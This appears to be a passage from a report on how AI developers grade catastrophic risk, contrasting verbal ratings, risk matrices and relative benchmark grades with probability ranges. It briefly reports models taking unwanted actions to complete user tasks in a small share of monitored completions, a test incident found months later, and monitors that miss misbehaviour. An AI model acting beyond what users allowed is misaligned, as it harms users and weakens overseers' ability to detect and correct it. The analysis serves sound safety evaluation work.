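METR had reached similar verdicts before. METR (2026) agreed with the rating of "very low" for Opus 4.6, despite finding some of the supporting claims weak, partly because weeks of use had passed without a major incident. One of the four incidents that Anthropic later disclosed involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Although it happened in a test rather than in ordinary use, it shows that a lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that the search for them was thorough.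 METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* likewise accepted a rating of "very low" but found that the report, which relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff, didn't adequately support it.

Some of Anthropic's documents contain values. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that some unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still be up to 100,000 cases in a billion completions, and more if the monitor misses some. The figure covers only misbehaviour that the monitor can recognise, so it can't be converted directly into a probability of catastrophe.

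### Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU code

A threshold makes an absolute argument testable if the developer fixes it in advance and states it in measurable terms. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling of the rate of progress relative to the rate before AI assistance. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, just under a doubling, and possibly by a factor of 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

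Biological threats have no comparably clear number. Mowshowitz reports that expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on biological scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's higher biology threshold probably hasn't been crossed, but objects that nobody has said what result would have crossed it. Without such a number, each result can look like a modest step from the previous one.

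Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its thresholds for AI research and biological weapons in its August report. Mowshowitz finds the AI research change acceptable but expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Some revisions may be improvements, but if developers published the new model's result under both the old and new definitions, readers could see whether the revision changed the decision.

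The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, uses arguments based on both absolute risk and comparison. Under the code, developers define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, and justify why a model's risks are acceptable. They may estimate a risk with a word such as "moderate", a matrix of probability and severity, or numerical ranges. The code doesn't set one maximum probability of catastrophe for all developers. It also relaxes the requirement for external evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.

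METR (2025) drafted a template for a company framework under the EU's AI Act, with separate sections on risk tiers, on deciding whether risk is acceptable, and on similarly safe or safer models. METR cautions that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company can complete every section and still choose a level of risk that other people would reject.

### Risk matrices and relative grades

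A risk matrix rates a hazard by combining a category for its probability with one for its severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is rated "low" if neither is high, "medium" if only one is high and "high" if both are.

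| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, minor errors | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Occasional, moderate errors | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare, serious errors | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The hazard with the lowest rating has more than twice the expected harm of the other two. Cox called risk matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of hazards in which the frequent ones are mild and the rare ones severe, because choosing at random would give better decisions. Many AI failures plausibly fit this pattern. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because very different risks can get the same rating.

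A finer matrix would reduce these errors, but its cells would still need numerical boundaries. People usually defend matrices as a way to discuss risks they can't measure. That is a reasonable argument for using a matrix to decide which hazards to investigate first, but not for using it to add up several "low" risks or decide how much to spend on reducing each one.

A model's grade can also depend on how other models perform. In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons introduced a scale for its safety benchmark, AILuminate, that compares a system's share of unsafe responses with that of a reference built from existing models. The table applies the scale's rules to two possible references.

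| Grade | Rule | If the reference fails 2% of the time | If it fails 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1–1% | 0.1–0.25% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% | 0.25–0.75% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% | 0.75–1.5% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% | Above 1.5% |

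A chatbot that fails 0.9% of the time is graded "very good" against the first reference and only "fair" against the second, although the chatbot hasn't changed. This shift may be useful to a buyer choosing among current chatbots, because the grade reflects what is currently achievable. But a hospital can't use the grade to decide whether a chatbot is safe enough to use at all. Only the top grade has a fixed limit, and even that limit is a failure rate on test prompts written to provoke unsafe responses.

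Grading a chatbot by the ratio of its failure rate to a reference rate cancels some grader errors but not others. If the grader misses half the unsafe responses from every model, the ratio stays the same. But suppose a chatbot truly fails 3.5% of the time and the reference 1%, and the grader wrongly flags another 1% of responses from each. The measured ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.25, and the grade improves from "poor" to "fair".

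### Are categories more honest than probabilities?

Defenders of categories reply that a probability of catastrophe would be made up. Nobody has a track record of predicting such events, and a figure like 0.3% suggests more precision than the evidence can support. Readers can at least see that a verbal rating is a judgement, and they are less likely to use it in a calculation as if it were a measurement.

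This is a good objection to single figures, but using a vague word instead doesn't remove the uncertainty. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The analysts had agreed on the wording without realising that they disagreed about the odds, and their readers couldn't tell either.

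Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* leaves a similar gap by calling the risk "very low" without giving a number. One example it gives of the harm it considers is a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If that likelihood starts at 2%, a 50% rise adds 1 percentage point. If "very low" means a 1% chance that the model causes this rise, the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the probability of catastrophe. If it means a 0.01% chance, the model adds 1 in a million. A government might accept the smaller risk and reject the larger one.

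A range of probabilities avoids false precision while still showing disagreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "very unlikely" as 0–10%. An AI developer could use much lower ranges and state which parts come from measurements and which from judgement. If it estimates the probability of a serious failure at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, it can work out whether release would be justified at each end. If release is justified at one end but not the other, describing the risk as "low" isn't enough to decide.
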